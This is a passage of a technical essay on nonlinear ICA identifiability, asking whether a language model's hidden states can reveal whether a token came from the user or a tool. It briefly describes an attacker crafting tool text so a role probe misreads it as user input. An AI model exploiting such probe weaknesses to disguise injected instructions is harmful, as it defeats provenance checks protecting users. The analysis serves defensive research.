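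Locatello and colleagues also tested the leading methods, which were all versions of the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs the image from them, while a penalty pushes those numbers towards independence. The researchers trained more than 12,000 models, using six of these methods on seven image collections with known factors, with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each. The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. Some runs separated the factors well, but the researchers could not identify those runs without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on another collection. They also found no evidence that disentangled representations reduced the number of examples needed to learn later tasks.

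That was the state of the field in 2018. The theorem did not rule out success on particular data, and Locatello and colleagues wrote that real data might have structure a method could exploit, provided its designers made their assumptions explicit. Some later work added an observed auxiliary variable, such as a time stamp or a class label. Other work kept the problem blind but restricted the mixing function, which also led to an explanation of why some of the VAEs had succeeded.

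### The same activations with the source in two places

The same argument applies to provenance. Suppose a toy hidden state has two coordinates, built from two independent standard Gaussian factors. The sign of the first factor gives the channel, positive for tool tokens and negative for user tokens, and the second factor is the topic. Model A stores the factors unchanged, so its first coordinate alone reveals the channel. Model B applies the quarter-turn rotation described above.

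| Token | State in model A | State in model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Tool | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Tool | (3, 0) | (0, −3) |
| User | (−2, 0) | (2, 0) |

In model B, the sign of the first coordinate has the opposite meaning at radius 2 and gives no information about the channel at radius 1 or 3. Yet large samples of activations from the two models form the same round Gaussian cloud. A blind method therefore receives the same input from both models and must treat it the same way, so it is wrong for at least one. Real models may not store the channel in anything like a spiral, but we could not determine whether they do from the distribution of their activations.

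It doesn't follow that model B has lost the channel. The rotation leaves the radius alone, so we can measure the radius, turn the point back by the right angle and read the sign, with no errors at all. In general, for any invertible $m$,

$$P(\text{channel} \mid m(h)) = P(\text{channel} \mid h),$$

so the best possible decoder has the same error rate before and after the scrambling. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) draws this contrast. Infinite unlabelled data do not solve the blind problem, whereas with labels even a classifier that just copies the labels of the nearest examples approaches the best possible accuracy as the data grow.

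The scrambling affects which kind of probe we should choose. In model B, a linear probe through the origin classifies at most about 74% of tokens correctly, and tightening the spiral lowers that limit towards 50%. A poor result from a linear probe could therefore mean either that the source is missing or that it is encoded nonlinearly. A more flexible probe could distinguish these cases, given enough labelled examples.

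The impossibility argument also has a gap that might matter for role tags. A continuous scrambling cannot split a cluster of points or join two separate clusters. If tool tokens and user tokens formed separate clusters, we could find the clusters without labels, but we could not tell which was which.

### Which restrictions on the mixing restore identifiability

A restriction on $f$ can make the sources identifiable only if it excludes the scramblings, and some natural restrictions don't. Requiring $f$ to preserve volume is not enough, because the radius-dependent rotation also preserves volume. Buchholz and colleagues proved that volume-preserving mixtures remain unidentifiable even if we know the distribution of the sources. They compare such maps to an incompressible fluid, which we can stir without changing its volume.

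To apply any of these conditions to a language model, we have to treat role, topic, tone and so on as the sources and the map from them to a hidden state as $f$. This step is an inference in every case below.

**Post-nonlinear mixing.** Taleb and Jutten proved the oldest of these results in 1999. It covers a linear mixture followed by a separate distortion of each recording, $x_i = f_i\big((As)_i\big)$, as when each microphone distorts loud sounds in its own way. It doesn't cover a transformer layer, which multiplies the distorted values by another matrix and so mixes them again, and the next layer repeats the process. A transformer also has no fixed $A$, as the linear case showed.

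A conformal map preserves angles, so close up it looks like a rotation combined with a uniform change of scale. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that conformal mixtures of two sources, with one fixed point, are identifiable up to a rotation. Buchholz and colleagues removed the rotation ambiguity under mild conditions on the densities and extended the result to three or more sources. They showed that the sources can be recovered up to order, sign, shifts and a common scale if at most one source is Gaussian.

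The condition permits few kinds of nonlinearity. By a theorem of Liouville's, a conformal map from a space of three or more dimensions to itself can only shift, rotate, rescale and possibly turn the space inside out around a point. Many more conformal maps exist when a few factors feed into a larger space, as they might in a hidden state with thousands of entries. But at each point the map would still have to magnify changes in role, topic and tone equally, apart from a fixed rescaling of each factor. A transformer's design doesn't enforce this, and a layer that amplified the effect of the role tag only for certain topics would break the condition.

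**Perpendicular effects.** Gresele and colleagues proposed a looser requirement, that the columns of the Jacobian of $f$ be perpendicular at every point, though their lengths can vary freely. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives $\partial x_i/\partial s_j$, and its $j$-th column is the direction in which the recordings move when source $j$ changes slightly. They based the requirement on the idea that speakers in a room don't normally choose their positions to suit one another.

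Buchholz and colleagues found that this rules out smooth, local scramblings such as the radius-dependent rotation. It does not rule out every false solution, because some mixtures of this kind produce a perfectly round distribution, which we can rotate without detection. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) proves full identifiability by also assuming that every combination of factor values is possible and that a technical condition limits how the perpendicular directions turn. The factors may be statistically dependent, which makes the result more relevant to text than anything in linear ICA. The result is consistent with the earlier impossibility theorems, which allow arbitrary mixing, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to them.

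They tested the effect of this restriction by training 720 invertible networks on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. The networks fitted the data equally well with or without a penalty for non-perpendicular columns. Those with the penalty often recovered the factors almost perfectly, but those without it consistently failed to recover them.

They also used the idea to explain the VAEs. A standard VAE models its uncertainty about each coordinate separately, and earlier work had shown that this pushes the columns towards right angles. When Simon and colleagues used a more flexible model of uncertainty, one standard disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on a collection of rendered 3D shapes. The pressure towards independence was still there, so it could not have produced the higher score alone.

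Pairing every text with every role tag, as Ye and colleagues did, could make a language model's inputs satisfy the requirement about combinations fairly well. The requirement of perpendicular effects seems less likely to hold, because the same researchers found that style can outweigh the tag, which suggests that the two move the hidden state in overlapping directions. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a probe's weights need not point in the direction the tag moves the state. The theorem also assumes that factors vary continuously, but a tag takes only a few values.

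**Structural sparsity.** Zheng, Ng and Zhang (2022), in *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA*, ask instead that each source affect only some of the recordings. Let $\mathcal{F}_i$ be the set of sources that influence recording $i$. For every source $k$ there must be a group of recordings $C_k$ that have only that source in common:

$$\bigcap_{i \in C_k} \mathcal{F}_i = \{k\}.$$

Suppose the first recording depends on sources 1 and 2, the second on 2 and 3, and the third on 1 and 3. Each pair of recordings then shares exactly one source, a different one for each pair. Zheng and colleagues prove that the sources are then identifiable up to order and a separate distortion of each, provided that $f$ is smooth and invertible, its Jacobian varies enough from point to point, and we choose the sparsest mixing function that fits the data. Sparsity helps because scrambling the sources usually makes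 the pattern of influences denser. Under similar conditions the approach even works for linear mixtures of Gaussians, where a rotation of the sources leaves their distribution unchanged but fills in the zeros of the mixing matrix.

Raw hidden states fit this condition poorly. A transformer writes to the residual stream through large matrices that typically have no zeros, so changing the role tag probably alters nearly every entry, and so does changing the topic. If every source influences every entry, the entries in any group all depend on the same sources, and the condition fails.

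*Diverse Influence Component Analysis* (Nguyen and Fu, 2025) assumes neither sparsity nor independence. Each row of the Jacobian lists how strongly the different sources affect one recording, and the paper requires these rows to point in sufficiently varied directions. Roughly, each source must dominate at least one recording positively and another negatively, so there must be at least twice as many recordings as sources. The method fits an invertible network while maximizing the volume spanned by the Jacobian's columns, with a cap on the size of each row.

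One test with three sources measured how much of the variation in the true sources the recovered ones explained, where 1 is perfect. The score was 0.90 with 40 recordings and 0.64 with five. An ordinary autoencoder scored 0.63 and 0.61, respectively.

Of all these conditions, this one seems the most promising for a transformer. It permits dense mixing and correlated sources, and it allows up to 2,048 sources in a hidden state of 4,096 entries. But on the common view that a hidden state contains more feature directions than entries, the number of sources is far above that limit. Even with few enough sources, the basic theorem requires some entries to respond mainly to the role tag at every point. Nguyen and Fu prove a version that requires this only at a dense enough set of points, with an error that shrinks as the set grows. Someone could check the requirement for role by changing the tag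 on a fixed text and comparing how much each entry moves with how much it moves when the topic or style changes.

**Independent mechanisms.** *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) sets out a family of conditions that likewise make no assumption about how the factors are distributed. The strictest requires that no two factors affect the same recording. This excludes shadows and reflections in pictures, and in a hidden state it would mean that role and topic used different entries. A weaker condition lets factors overlap as long as the Jacobian of the mixing has more zeros when the mixing is described in terms of the true factors than in any other way. For single-number factors, this holds if each one shares less than half of its recordings with the others. The dense matrices in a transformer make both conditions less likely to hold.

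A further condition requires the factors to contribute separately, so that $f(s) = \sum_i f_i(s_i)$. The residual stream is a sum, but its terms come from layers and attention heads, not from factors. If a head attends to a command more strongly when the command appears under the user tag, the effect of the command depends on the role, and no separate $f_i$ can express that. Matthes and colleagues also consider versions that forbid only higher-order interactions between factors, but they regard the derivatives these need as infeasible to compute.

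Cunningham (2026), in *Disentanglement Beyond Generative Models with Riemannian ICA*, argues that nonlinear ICA is a poor theory of modern networks because it usually assumes a single invertible map for all the data, which many pretrained encoders don't have. Cunningham instead tests, one data point at a time, whether the density factorises to second order along curves through that point. The test combines the second derivatives of the log density with a measure of curvature derived from the network.

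This condition assumes less about a transformer's layers than the others do, but it also guarantees less. Passing the test at a point is necessary but not sufficient for the factors to be independent nearby, and the axes found at one token may not match those found at another. Cunningham recovered the true sources in controlled problems where the density and the geometry were known. For a language model, someone would first have to estimate how the density of its hidden states curves in thousands of dimensions.

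## How an observed auxiliary variable makes the sources identifiable

If we observe another variable alongside each mixture, the mixing function only has to be smooth and invertible. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner, 2019) calls this an auxiliary variable, $u$. For two people talking in a room, $u$ could be the minute of the recording, as long as each person talks more loudly in some minutes than in others. For a hidden state, $u$ could be the role tag.

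Their model is

$$x = f(s), \qquad \log p(s \mid u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i(s_i, u).$$

There are as many recordings as sources. The term $q_i$ is the log-density of source $i$ at a given value of $u$. Because the joint log-density is the sum of these terms, the sources are independent once we fix $u$, though they may be dependent overall. For example, if both people raise their voices in the same minutes, their loud moments tend to coincide over the whole recording, even if we can't predict anything about one voice from the other within any single minute.

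We can't compute $u$ from the mixture. Suppose $x_1 = s_1 + s_2$ and we choose $u = x_1$. Then $s_1 = u - s_2$, so given $u$, either source determines the other and they are no longer independent. If a function of $x$ could serve as $u$, the mixture alone would be enough to find the sources, which the 1999 theorem rules out.

### Telling true pairs from shuffled ones

To find the sources, Hyvärinen and colleagues train a classifier on an artificial task. They collect pairs $(x, u)$ that occurred together, and make a second set by shuffling the values of $u$ so that each $x$ gets a random one. A neural network then learns to distinguish true pairs from shuffled ones. This is a form of contrastive learning, in which a model learns from comparisons built out of the data instead of from human labels. The network's score for a pair has to take the form

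$$r(x,u) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big),$$

and $1/(1+e^{-r})$ is its estimate of the probability that the pair is true. Each $h_i$ is a learned feature of the recordings. A feature can interact with $u$ through its own $\psi_i$, but the features meet only in the sum.

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best score is the logarithm of how much more often the pair occurs in the true set than in the shuffled one, or $\log p(x \mid u) - \log p(x)$. If we rewrite both densities in terms of the sources, each picks up the same factor from the Jacobian of the mixing function, and the two factors cancel. What remains is

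$$\sum_i \psi_i\big(h_i(x), u\big) = \sum_i q_i(s_i, u) - \log p(s).$$

The mixing function now appears in the equation only through the features. We still have to show that the two sides can be equal only if each feature depends on a single source.

Write $y = h(x)$ for the features and $s_i = v_i(y)$ for source $i$ as a function of them, which requires $h$ to be invertible. Differentiate both sides with respect to two different features, $y_j$ and $y_k$. The left side vanishes, because none of its terms contains both. The right side gives

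$$\sum_i \left[ q_i''(s_i,u)\,\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k} + q_i'(s_i,u)\,\frac{\partial^2 v_i}{\partial y_j \partial y_k} \right] = c_{jk}(y),$$

where the primes are derivatives with respect to $s_i$, and $c_{jk}$ comes from $\log p(s)$ and does not involve $u$. At a fixed point $y$, this is a linear equation in $2n$ unknowns, namely a product of derivatives and a cross-derivative for each source. Changing $u$ changes the coefficients $q_i''$ and $q_i'$ but not the unknowns, so every further value of $u$ gives another equation in the same unknowns. Subtracting the equation for a reference value $u_0$ removes $c_{jk}$ and leaves zero on the right.

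If $2n$ of these differences are linearly independent, every unknown must be zero. The product $\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_j}\frac{\partial v_i}{\partial y_k}$ is therefore zero for every pair of features, so source $i$ depends on at most one of them at that point. Because the map from features to sources is invertible, each source depends on exactly one feature, and no two sources depend on the same one. The pairing also can't change between regions, because the map would not be invertible where it changed.

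Their Theorem 1 guarantees that the features are the true sources, up to order and a separate invertible distortion of each. It assumes infinite data, smooth log-densities, an invertible and smooth $h$, and enough variation in $u$.

### How much $u$ has to vary

Hyvärinen and colleagues call the last condition the assumption of variability, and regard it as the only one that isn't weak or natural. For each value of $u$, collect the slope and curvature of every source's log-density in one vector,

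$$w(y,u) = \big(q_1', \ldots, q_n',\; q_1'', \ldots, q_n''\big),$$

with each $q_i$ evaluated at $y_i$. At every point $y$ there must be $2n+1$ values $u_0, \ldots, u_{2n}$ such that the $2n$ differences $w(y,u_j) - w(y,u_0)$ are linearly independent. Two sources therefore need at least five values of $u$, and ten sources need 21.

The assumption can fail however many values of $u$ we observe. If two sources have the same density as each other at every value of $u$, their slopes and curvatures are equal wherever $y_1 = y_2$, so only two of the four entries of $w$ can vary separately there.

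Theorem 2 shows that it also fails for a common family of distributions. A source is conditionally exponential of order $k$ if

$$p(s_i \mid u) = \frac{Q_i(s_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\!\left[\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(s_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\right].$$

The functions $T_{ij}$ are fixed, and $u$ changes only their weights $\lambda_{ij}$ and the normalising constant $Z_i$. At order one, each source has a single weight, so changing that weight changes the slope and the curvature in a fixed ratio. The differences between the $w$ vectors then span at most $n$ dimensions, but the proof of Theorem 1 requires them to span $2n$.

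With two or more weights per source, the assumption holds almost surely if the weights vary independently over a set of non-zero size and the vectors $(T_{ij}', T_{ij}'')$ for the same source are not all proportional. Gaussian sources whose mean and variance both change meet this condition, because their two functions, $s$ and $s^2$, give the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(2s, 2)$, which are never proportional. Hyvärinen and colleagues remark that such sources are excluded, but this contradicts their own condition.

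Theorem 3 still applies to sources of order one. It requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ whose weight differences form an invertible matrix, which at order one means $n+1$ values, or three for two sources. Its guarantee is weaker, because the network recovers the functions $T_{ij}(s_i)$ only up to an unknown linear mixture. This reduces the nonlinear problem to a linear one, which still has to be solved.

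### An example in which only the variances change

Take two Gaussian sources with mean zero, and let $u$ have three values.

| $u$ | Variance of $s_1$ | Variance of $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |

These sources are conditionally exponential of order one, with $T_i(s_i) = s_i^2$ and $\lambda_i = -1/(2\sigma_i^2)$, where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance. Without $u$, the radius-dependent rotation could mix them undetected. At $u = 1$, the points form an ellipse, and the same rotation would bend it, which makes the mixing detectable.

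Now compare how densely the recordings fall at the same point $x$ under two values of $u$. The Jacobian cancels again, so

$$\log p(x \mid u{=}1) - \log p(x \mid u{=}0) = \tfrac{3}{8}s_1^2 - \log 2.$$

At a point where $s_1 = 2$, the recordings are about 2.24 times as dense under $u = 1$ as under $u = 0$, whatever $s_2$ is and however complicated the mixing. Comparing $u = 2$ with $u = 0$ gives $s_2^2$ in the same way.

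This reading relied on knowing the table. Without it, we would know only that each comparison equals some weighted sum of $s_1^2$ and $s_2^2$ plus a constant. Linear ICA could find the weights if the two squares were independent when we pool all values of $u$, but in this example they aren't. With three equally likely values of $u$, their covariance is −1, because at most one source has the larger variance at a time. Adding a fourth value at which both variances are 4 would make the squares independent.

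Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* that at order one we can remove the linear ambiguity without that extra independence if the $T_i$ are non-monotonic, meaning that each both rises and falls. The square is one such function. To see why it works, suppose that $s_1^2 = a z_1^2 + b z_2^2$, where the proposed sources $z_1$ and $z_2$ are related to the true ones by a smooth invertible map. The left side has zero gradient along the whole line $s_1 = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are both non-zero, the right side has zero gradient only at the point $z = 0$. A smooth invertible map cannot turn a line into a point, so one of the weights must be zero and the proposed sources are unmixed. Only the order of the sources and the scale and overall sign of each remain unknown.

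If $u$ changes only the means of Gaussian sources, we can't separate them this way. Suppose both variances stay at one and the means are $\mu(u)$. If we rotate the sources by $U$, the means become $U\mu(u)$, but the rotated variables are still Gaussian and independent at every value of $u$. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that a linear ambiguity remains in this case. Observing $u$ therefore rules out nonlinear mixing of the sources, but not the rotation that also prevents linear ICA from recovering Gaussian sources.

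### Time, history and a second view

*Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) had already used the position in a time series as $u$. The method cuts the series into segments and trains a network to predict which segment each moment came from. To do this well, the network has to represent how the sources' distributions change over time. The main model in the paper's theory has order one, so Hyvärinen and Morioka then apply linear ICA to the network's last hidden layer. Class labels can replace segment numbers without any change to the method.

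Permutation-contrastive learning, introduced in 2017, uses the previous observation as $u$. A network learns to distinguish pairs of consecutive observations, $(x(t), x(t-1))$, from pairs in which the second observation comes from a random time. This can separate sources that have identical distributions and constant variance, because it relies on how each source depends on its own past. That dependence has to be sufficiently non-Gaussian. In a stationary Gaussian series, the past changes only the mean of the next value, so the sources can be separated only if their autocorrelations differ.

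*The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) showed that a second measurement of the same sources can also serve as $u$. The two measurements may have different mixing functions, whereas permutation-contrastive learning assumes the same function at every moment. If both sensors receive corrupted versions of the sources, however, we can recover the sources only up to that corruption.

Hyvärinen and colleagues tested their general method on five artificial sources mixed by a random neural network, using about 65,000 data points. The method performed about as well as time-contrastive learning, although they did not enforce Theorem 1's requirement that the features be invertible.

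### Fitting the whole distribution instead

A classifier can succeed at the artificial task without learning what is needed to recover the sources. Khemakhem and colleagues made data in which the mean of one recording varied so much between segments that the segment could be identified from this recording alone. Time-contrastive learning classified the segments accurately but did not recover the sources. This result is consistent with the theory, which assumes that the network learns the exact log-densities. Accurate classification with finite data doesn't show that it has learned them.

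The identifiable variational autoencoder (VAE) avoids this failure by modelling the full distribution of the recordings given $u$. An ordinary VAE assumes one fixed distribution for its underlying variables. The identifiable version gives each variable a distribution from an exponential family whose parameters depend on $u$. Training maximises a lower bound on the likelihood of the data. The model also allows noise with a known distribution and fewer sources than recordings, which a hidden state with thousands of entries would probably need.

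The basic theorem requires $nk+1$ values of $u$ and leaves a linear ambiguity, like Theorem 3 of Hyvärinen and colleagues. With at least two weights per source and some extra smoothness, Khemakhem and colleagues remove the mixing between different sources. In a test with five sources and 40 segments of 1,000 samples each, the correlation between the true and recovered sources averaged above 0.95. An ordinary VAE and two variants designed for disentanglement did not recover the sources.

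In the published paper, Khemakhem and colleagues claimed that the result extended to discrete observations. They later found an error in the proof and withdrew the claim, although their experiments suggest that it may still be true. So the result is unproven if we treat the tokens, rather than the hidden states, as the mixture.

*Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (Hälvä, Le Corff and colleagues, 2021) drops the observed $u$ and allows noise of unknown distribution. It relies instead on dependence within each source across time or space. For some pair of positions, this dependence must not vanish over any whole region of values, and at most one source may have nearly Gaussian dependence. The sources must also be independent of each other without conditioning, and their distribution must stay the same across positions. These assumptions suit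 brain recordings better than text.

### Recovering a block of variables

Finding every source separately may be more than we need. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the underlying variables into a block $c$ that stays the same between two versions of an observation, which they call content, and a block that may change, which they call style. For images, the second version might have altered colours. A function block-identifies the content if its output $\hat{c}$ satisfies

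$$\hat{c} = h(c)$$

for some invertible $h$. The output then contains all the information about the content block and nothing else, though the variables inside the block may remain mixed together.

This weaker goal lets them drop independence altogether. Content variables may depend on one another, and content may influence style. The mixing function must still be smooth and invertible, the density must be positive almost everywhere, and every style variable must have some chance of changing. They train an encoder $g$ to minimise

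$$E\,\|g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\|^2 - H\big(g(x)\big),$$

where $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ are the two versions and $H$ is the entropy of the output. The first term pushes out style, because an output that depended on style would differ between the versions. The entropy term stops the encoder from giving a constant output, and rewards it for keeping all the content. This objective approximates what popular contrastive methods for images already optimise.

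A test of the theorem used artificial data with five variables in each block and measured how well the encoder's output predicted each block. A score of 1 means perfect prediction.

| Chance that each style variable changes | Dependence within blocks | Style depends on content | Content score | Style score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | no | no | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| 75% | yes | no | 0.98 | 0.37 |
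| 75% | yes | yes | 0.99 | 0.80 |

The encoder may have removed style despite the 0.80 in the last row. When content influences style, an output that contains only content still predicts style fairly well. Someone who trained a probe for style on this output could easily conclude, mistakenly, that it contained style.

Rendered pictures of seven kinds of object were harder, because ordinary image edits don't change exactly one factor. When the two versions of a picture differed only by small random crops, the encoder's output predicted the background colour perfectly but scored 0.14 for the kind of object. Adding colour distortion raised the object score to 1.00 and lowered the background score to 0.02.

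To isolate role in a language model, we would need pairs of texts that share a role and can differ in everything else. If we instead paired the same text under two different tags, the method would keep the text and discard the role, because only the role differs. The theorem also assumes continuous variables, although von Kügelgen and colleagues expect it to hold more broadly.

### Giving each source its own auxiliary variable

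Liu (2025), in *Self-sufficient Independent Component Analysis for Demixing Flows*, asks for more than independence given a shared $u$. Each source $s_i$ has its own auxiliary variable $u_i$, and once we know $u_i$, neither the other sources nor their auxiliary variables may help to predict $s_i$:

$$p(s \mid u_1, \ldots, u_n) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid u_i).$$

The auxiliary variables may depend on each other. For a sequence, Liu takes $u_i$ at each moment to be the values of the same source at all other moments. These values don't have to be observed in advance, because the algorithm estimates them along with the sources as it gradually unmixes the data.

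Liu proves that the sources are identifiable, up to their order and a separate distortion of each, if they depend on their contexts in sufficiently different ways. The mixed derivatives of each source's conditional log-density, with respect to its present value and its values at other moments, form a vector. Each vector must be non-zero, and no two may be proportional. Two Gaussian sources can meet these conditions if, for example, one depends on the moments immediately before and after and the other on moments two steps away. Their contexts change only their means, so they would stay mixed if they had a shared $u$ and no other structure. If two Gaussian sources have the same conditional distribution after rescaling, every rotation of them also satisfies the model, so they can't be separated.

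When the density is positive everywhere, the assumption holds at every moment if and only if the sources are independent as whole sequences. Topic and role in a conversation probably don't meet this condition, because what a user asks about affects what the tools return.

### How much data the method needs

All of these guarantees assume unlimited data. Lyu and Fu (2022), in *On Finite-Sample Identifiability of Contrastive Learning-Based Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, gave the first bound for a finite number of samples, $N$, under the scheme of Hyvärinen and colleagues. They measure failure by the cross-derivatives $\partial^2 v_i/\partial y_j \partial y_k$ from the proof of Theorem 1, which are zero when each source has its own feature. Leaving out constants, their bound on the mean squared size of these derivatives is

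$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\left(R_N + \nu + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N}}\right)^{1/2},$$

and it holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of differences in the variability assumption, so it is close to zero when the effects of $u$ are nearly linearly dependent. $R_N$ measures the complexity of the network and shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The remaining term, $\nu$, is the error of the best network of the chosen size, and more data does not reduce it.

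If $\nu$ is negligible, the bound falls as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Halving $\sigma$ multiplies the bound by four, and offsetting that takes 256 times as much data. The error on real data may be smaller than the upper bound, but values of $u$ that barely satisfy the variability assumption could still be useless in practice.

The bound also implies a trade-off in network size, since a larger network lowers $\nu$ but raises $R_N$. Lyu and Fu saw this in an experiment with two sources and five time segments, the smallest number of segments that Theorem 1 allows. With 5,000 or 10,000 samples, recovery improved as they widened the hidden layers from 4 units to 64, then got worse as they widened them further.

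Jiang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposes a simpler rule, in which the number of samples needed is proportional to

$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 \Delta}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of sources and $\varepsilon$ is one minus the average correlation between true and recovered sources. $\Delta$ is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the source distributions at any two values of $u$. This divergence measures how easily we can tell two distributions apart. Jiang presents matching upper and lower bounds.

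The rule can't be right in general, because a positive $\Delta$ is a much weaker condition than variability. Suppose $u$ moves the means of two Gaussian sources from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and leaves both variances at one. Then $\Delta$ is 2 and the rule gives a finite sample size, but the sources can still be rotated freely, so no amount of data will separate them.

Jiang's experiments are also inconclusive. The error should fall as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ samples, but in the best training set-up it was almost constant, with a fitted exponent of −0.0014 instead of −0.5. Jiang attributes this to imperfect optimisation, and the error did fall with more data when training started near the true solution. However, for ten sources, 5,000 samples and $\Delta = 1$, Jiang reports an error of 0.10 in one experiment and between 0.53 and 0.65 in another. The paper's advice to collect about $500d/\Delta$ samples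 for an error of 0.10 is therefore unreliable.

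## Which auxiliary variables a language model supplies

At least four variables in a language model could serve as $u$: the role tag above a token, the token's position, the document or conversation it belongs to, and the next token. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes the theory as requiring that the components be independent given $u$ and that $u$ change their distributions sufficiently. We must also observe $u$, and the mixing function must be the same for every value of $u$, so $u$ can affect the mixture only through the components.

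Treating a hidden state as the mixture, and variables such as topic, style and perceived role as its components, is again an inference.

### Five role tags are enough for two components

Software writes the role tags, so we observe them. The five tags supply five values of $u$. Theorem 1 of Hyvärinen and colleagues requires $2n+1$ values for $n$ components, so five values are enough for two components, such as perceived role and topic. Adding style as a third component would require seven values. A model without a separate reasoning tag has four values, enough for only one component. To recover as many components as a Llama-2 state has entries, we would need 8,193 tags. The theorem for sources of order one requires only $n+1$ values, so five tags would allow four components, but they would remain in an unknown linear mixture.

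The tag also has to shift the distribution of each component. In ordinary chat logs it probably does, because system prompts, user questions and web pages differ in both topic and style. The components are less likely to be independent given the tag. Among tool outputs, for example, invoices are formal and concern money, while forum posts are casual and concern almost anything, so topic and style still depend on each other when we know the tag.

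Because the tag is part of the model's input, it may also affect the hidden state directly. If it does, the mixing function differs from tag to tag, and the Jacobians in the proof no longer cancel. We could instead make the channel one of the components, but that component would then have a single value under each tag and no density to differentiate. *Neural operator discovery from heterogeneous trajectories* (2026) discusses this limiting case for a method that learns from recordings of many systems. The recordings are grouped by system, and this grouping serves as $u$, although each system's factors are constants. The grouping still removes the ambiguity, but the method relies on its own training objective instead of the likelihood that Khemakhem and colleagues used.

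A graded component, such as how strongly the activations mark a token as the user's, would avoid the problem because it can vary under a single tag. But its distributions under different tags must overlap, since the proof compares densities at the same point under several values of $u$. Suppose the component is normal with standard deviation 1 and has mean −1 under the user tag and 1 under the tool tag. At 0.5, the density is about 2.7 times as high under the tool tag as under the user tag, and we could estimate that ratio from data. If the means were −5 and 5, a typical user value would be ten standard deviations from the tool mean, and no realistic sample would contain a tool token there.

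The more accurately a probe can read the tag from a hidden state, the less useful the tag is as an auxiliary variable. If the probe never made a mistake, the tag would be a function of the state, and the auxiliary variable $u$ cannot be a function of the state.

### More values from position and documents

We can combine several observed quantities into one $u$. For example, Hyvärinen and colleagues suggest pairing the time index with the previous observation. If we divided conversations into 100 bands by position, the pair of role and band could take up to 500 values, nominally enough for 249 components.

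The real number could be much lower. Suppose role $r$ and band $b$ each add their own term to the log-densities. The slopes and curvatures in the vector $w$ then add up too, and every difference that the variability assumption uses has the form

$$w(y,(r,b)) - w(y,(r_0,b_0)) = \big[\alpha_r(y) - \alpha_{r_0}(y)\big] + \big[\beta_b(y) - \beta_{b_0}(y)\big].$$

Five roles give at most 4 independent differences and 100 bands give at most 99, so the 500 combinations of role and band span at most 103 dimensions, enough for 51 components. If position shifts only one component, it can change only the slope and curvature of that component's density. Position then adds at most two dimensions to the four from roles, and the total of six is enough for three components.

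Position has other drawbacks. Many combinations of source and position never occur, since the system prompt normally comes at the start. A late token's representation also depends on more earlier tokens than an early one's, so position probably changes the mixing. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found that adding general instructions before the key instruction affected models more than adding them after it. This shows that order matters, but not that it has the kind of effect the theorem requires.

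The software usually tracks which file, page or session a token came from, and this document identity can take thousands of values. Documents differ widely in topic, style and language, so the components' distributions should vary widely between them. Conditioning on document identity also makes independence more plausible, because much of the link between topic and style comes from differences between documents. Some of that link remains within a document, as when an email opens with a friendly greeting and turns formal at the payment terms.

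In ordinary logs, though, a document usually arrives through one channel, so the document determines the role. With 2,000 documents and five tags, we would have only 2,000 of the 10,000 possible combinations. Wrapping every document in every tag supplies the other 8,000. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) did this with 700 web documents to train probes on a Qwen and a Gemma model. With four tags, such a collection has 2,800 values of $u$. If the effects of tag and document add, these values span at most 702 dimensions, enough for 351 components. But because every tag covers the same documents, the tag no longer shifts topic or style, and all the variation in those components must come from the documents.

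### Observing the variable we want to recover

Using the role tag as $u$ to recover the role is partly circular, but we need the software's record of the tag only while fitting. The fitted features $h(x)$ take only the hidden state as input, so we can later apply them to text whose tag is missing or misleading, such as an email that a user has pasted into the chat.

An ordinary probe offers the same benefit and doesn't need independent components. The reason to use ICA would be to separate the other components. Hyvärinen and colleagues argue that someone who has class labels may still want to understand the structure of the data or find features that predict other labels. Instruction-or-data status could be one of those other labels. If the tag shifted the distribution of this status enough, and the status were independent of the other components given the tag, one of the features might isolate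 it. A few hand-labelled examples would then show which feature that was.

The features are valid only while the mixing function stays the same. Fine-tuning the model changes that function, so the old features no longer invert it. A new chat template or much longer conversations might have a similar effect.

A change in the distributions causes a different kind of failure. In the earlier example, the component has mean −1 under the user tag and 1 under the tool tag, and labeling everything above zero "tool" is right about 84% of the time. If an attacker writes tool text for which the component averages −1, the features may still recover the component perfectly, but the threshold assigns 84% of the attacker's tokens to the user. If the attacker's text produces values that never occurred during fitting, even the recovered component may be wrong, because no data constrained the features at those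 values.

### Why ordinary conversations cannot separate tag from style

Ye and colleagues point out that tags and style are perfectly correlated in conversations with role labels. In a simplified log of 1,000 tokens, the correlation would look like this:

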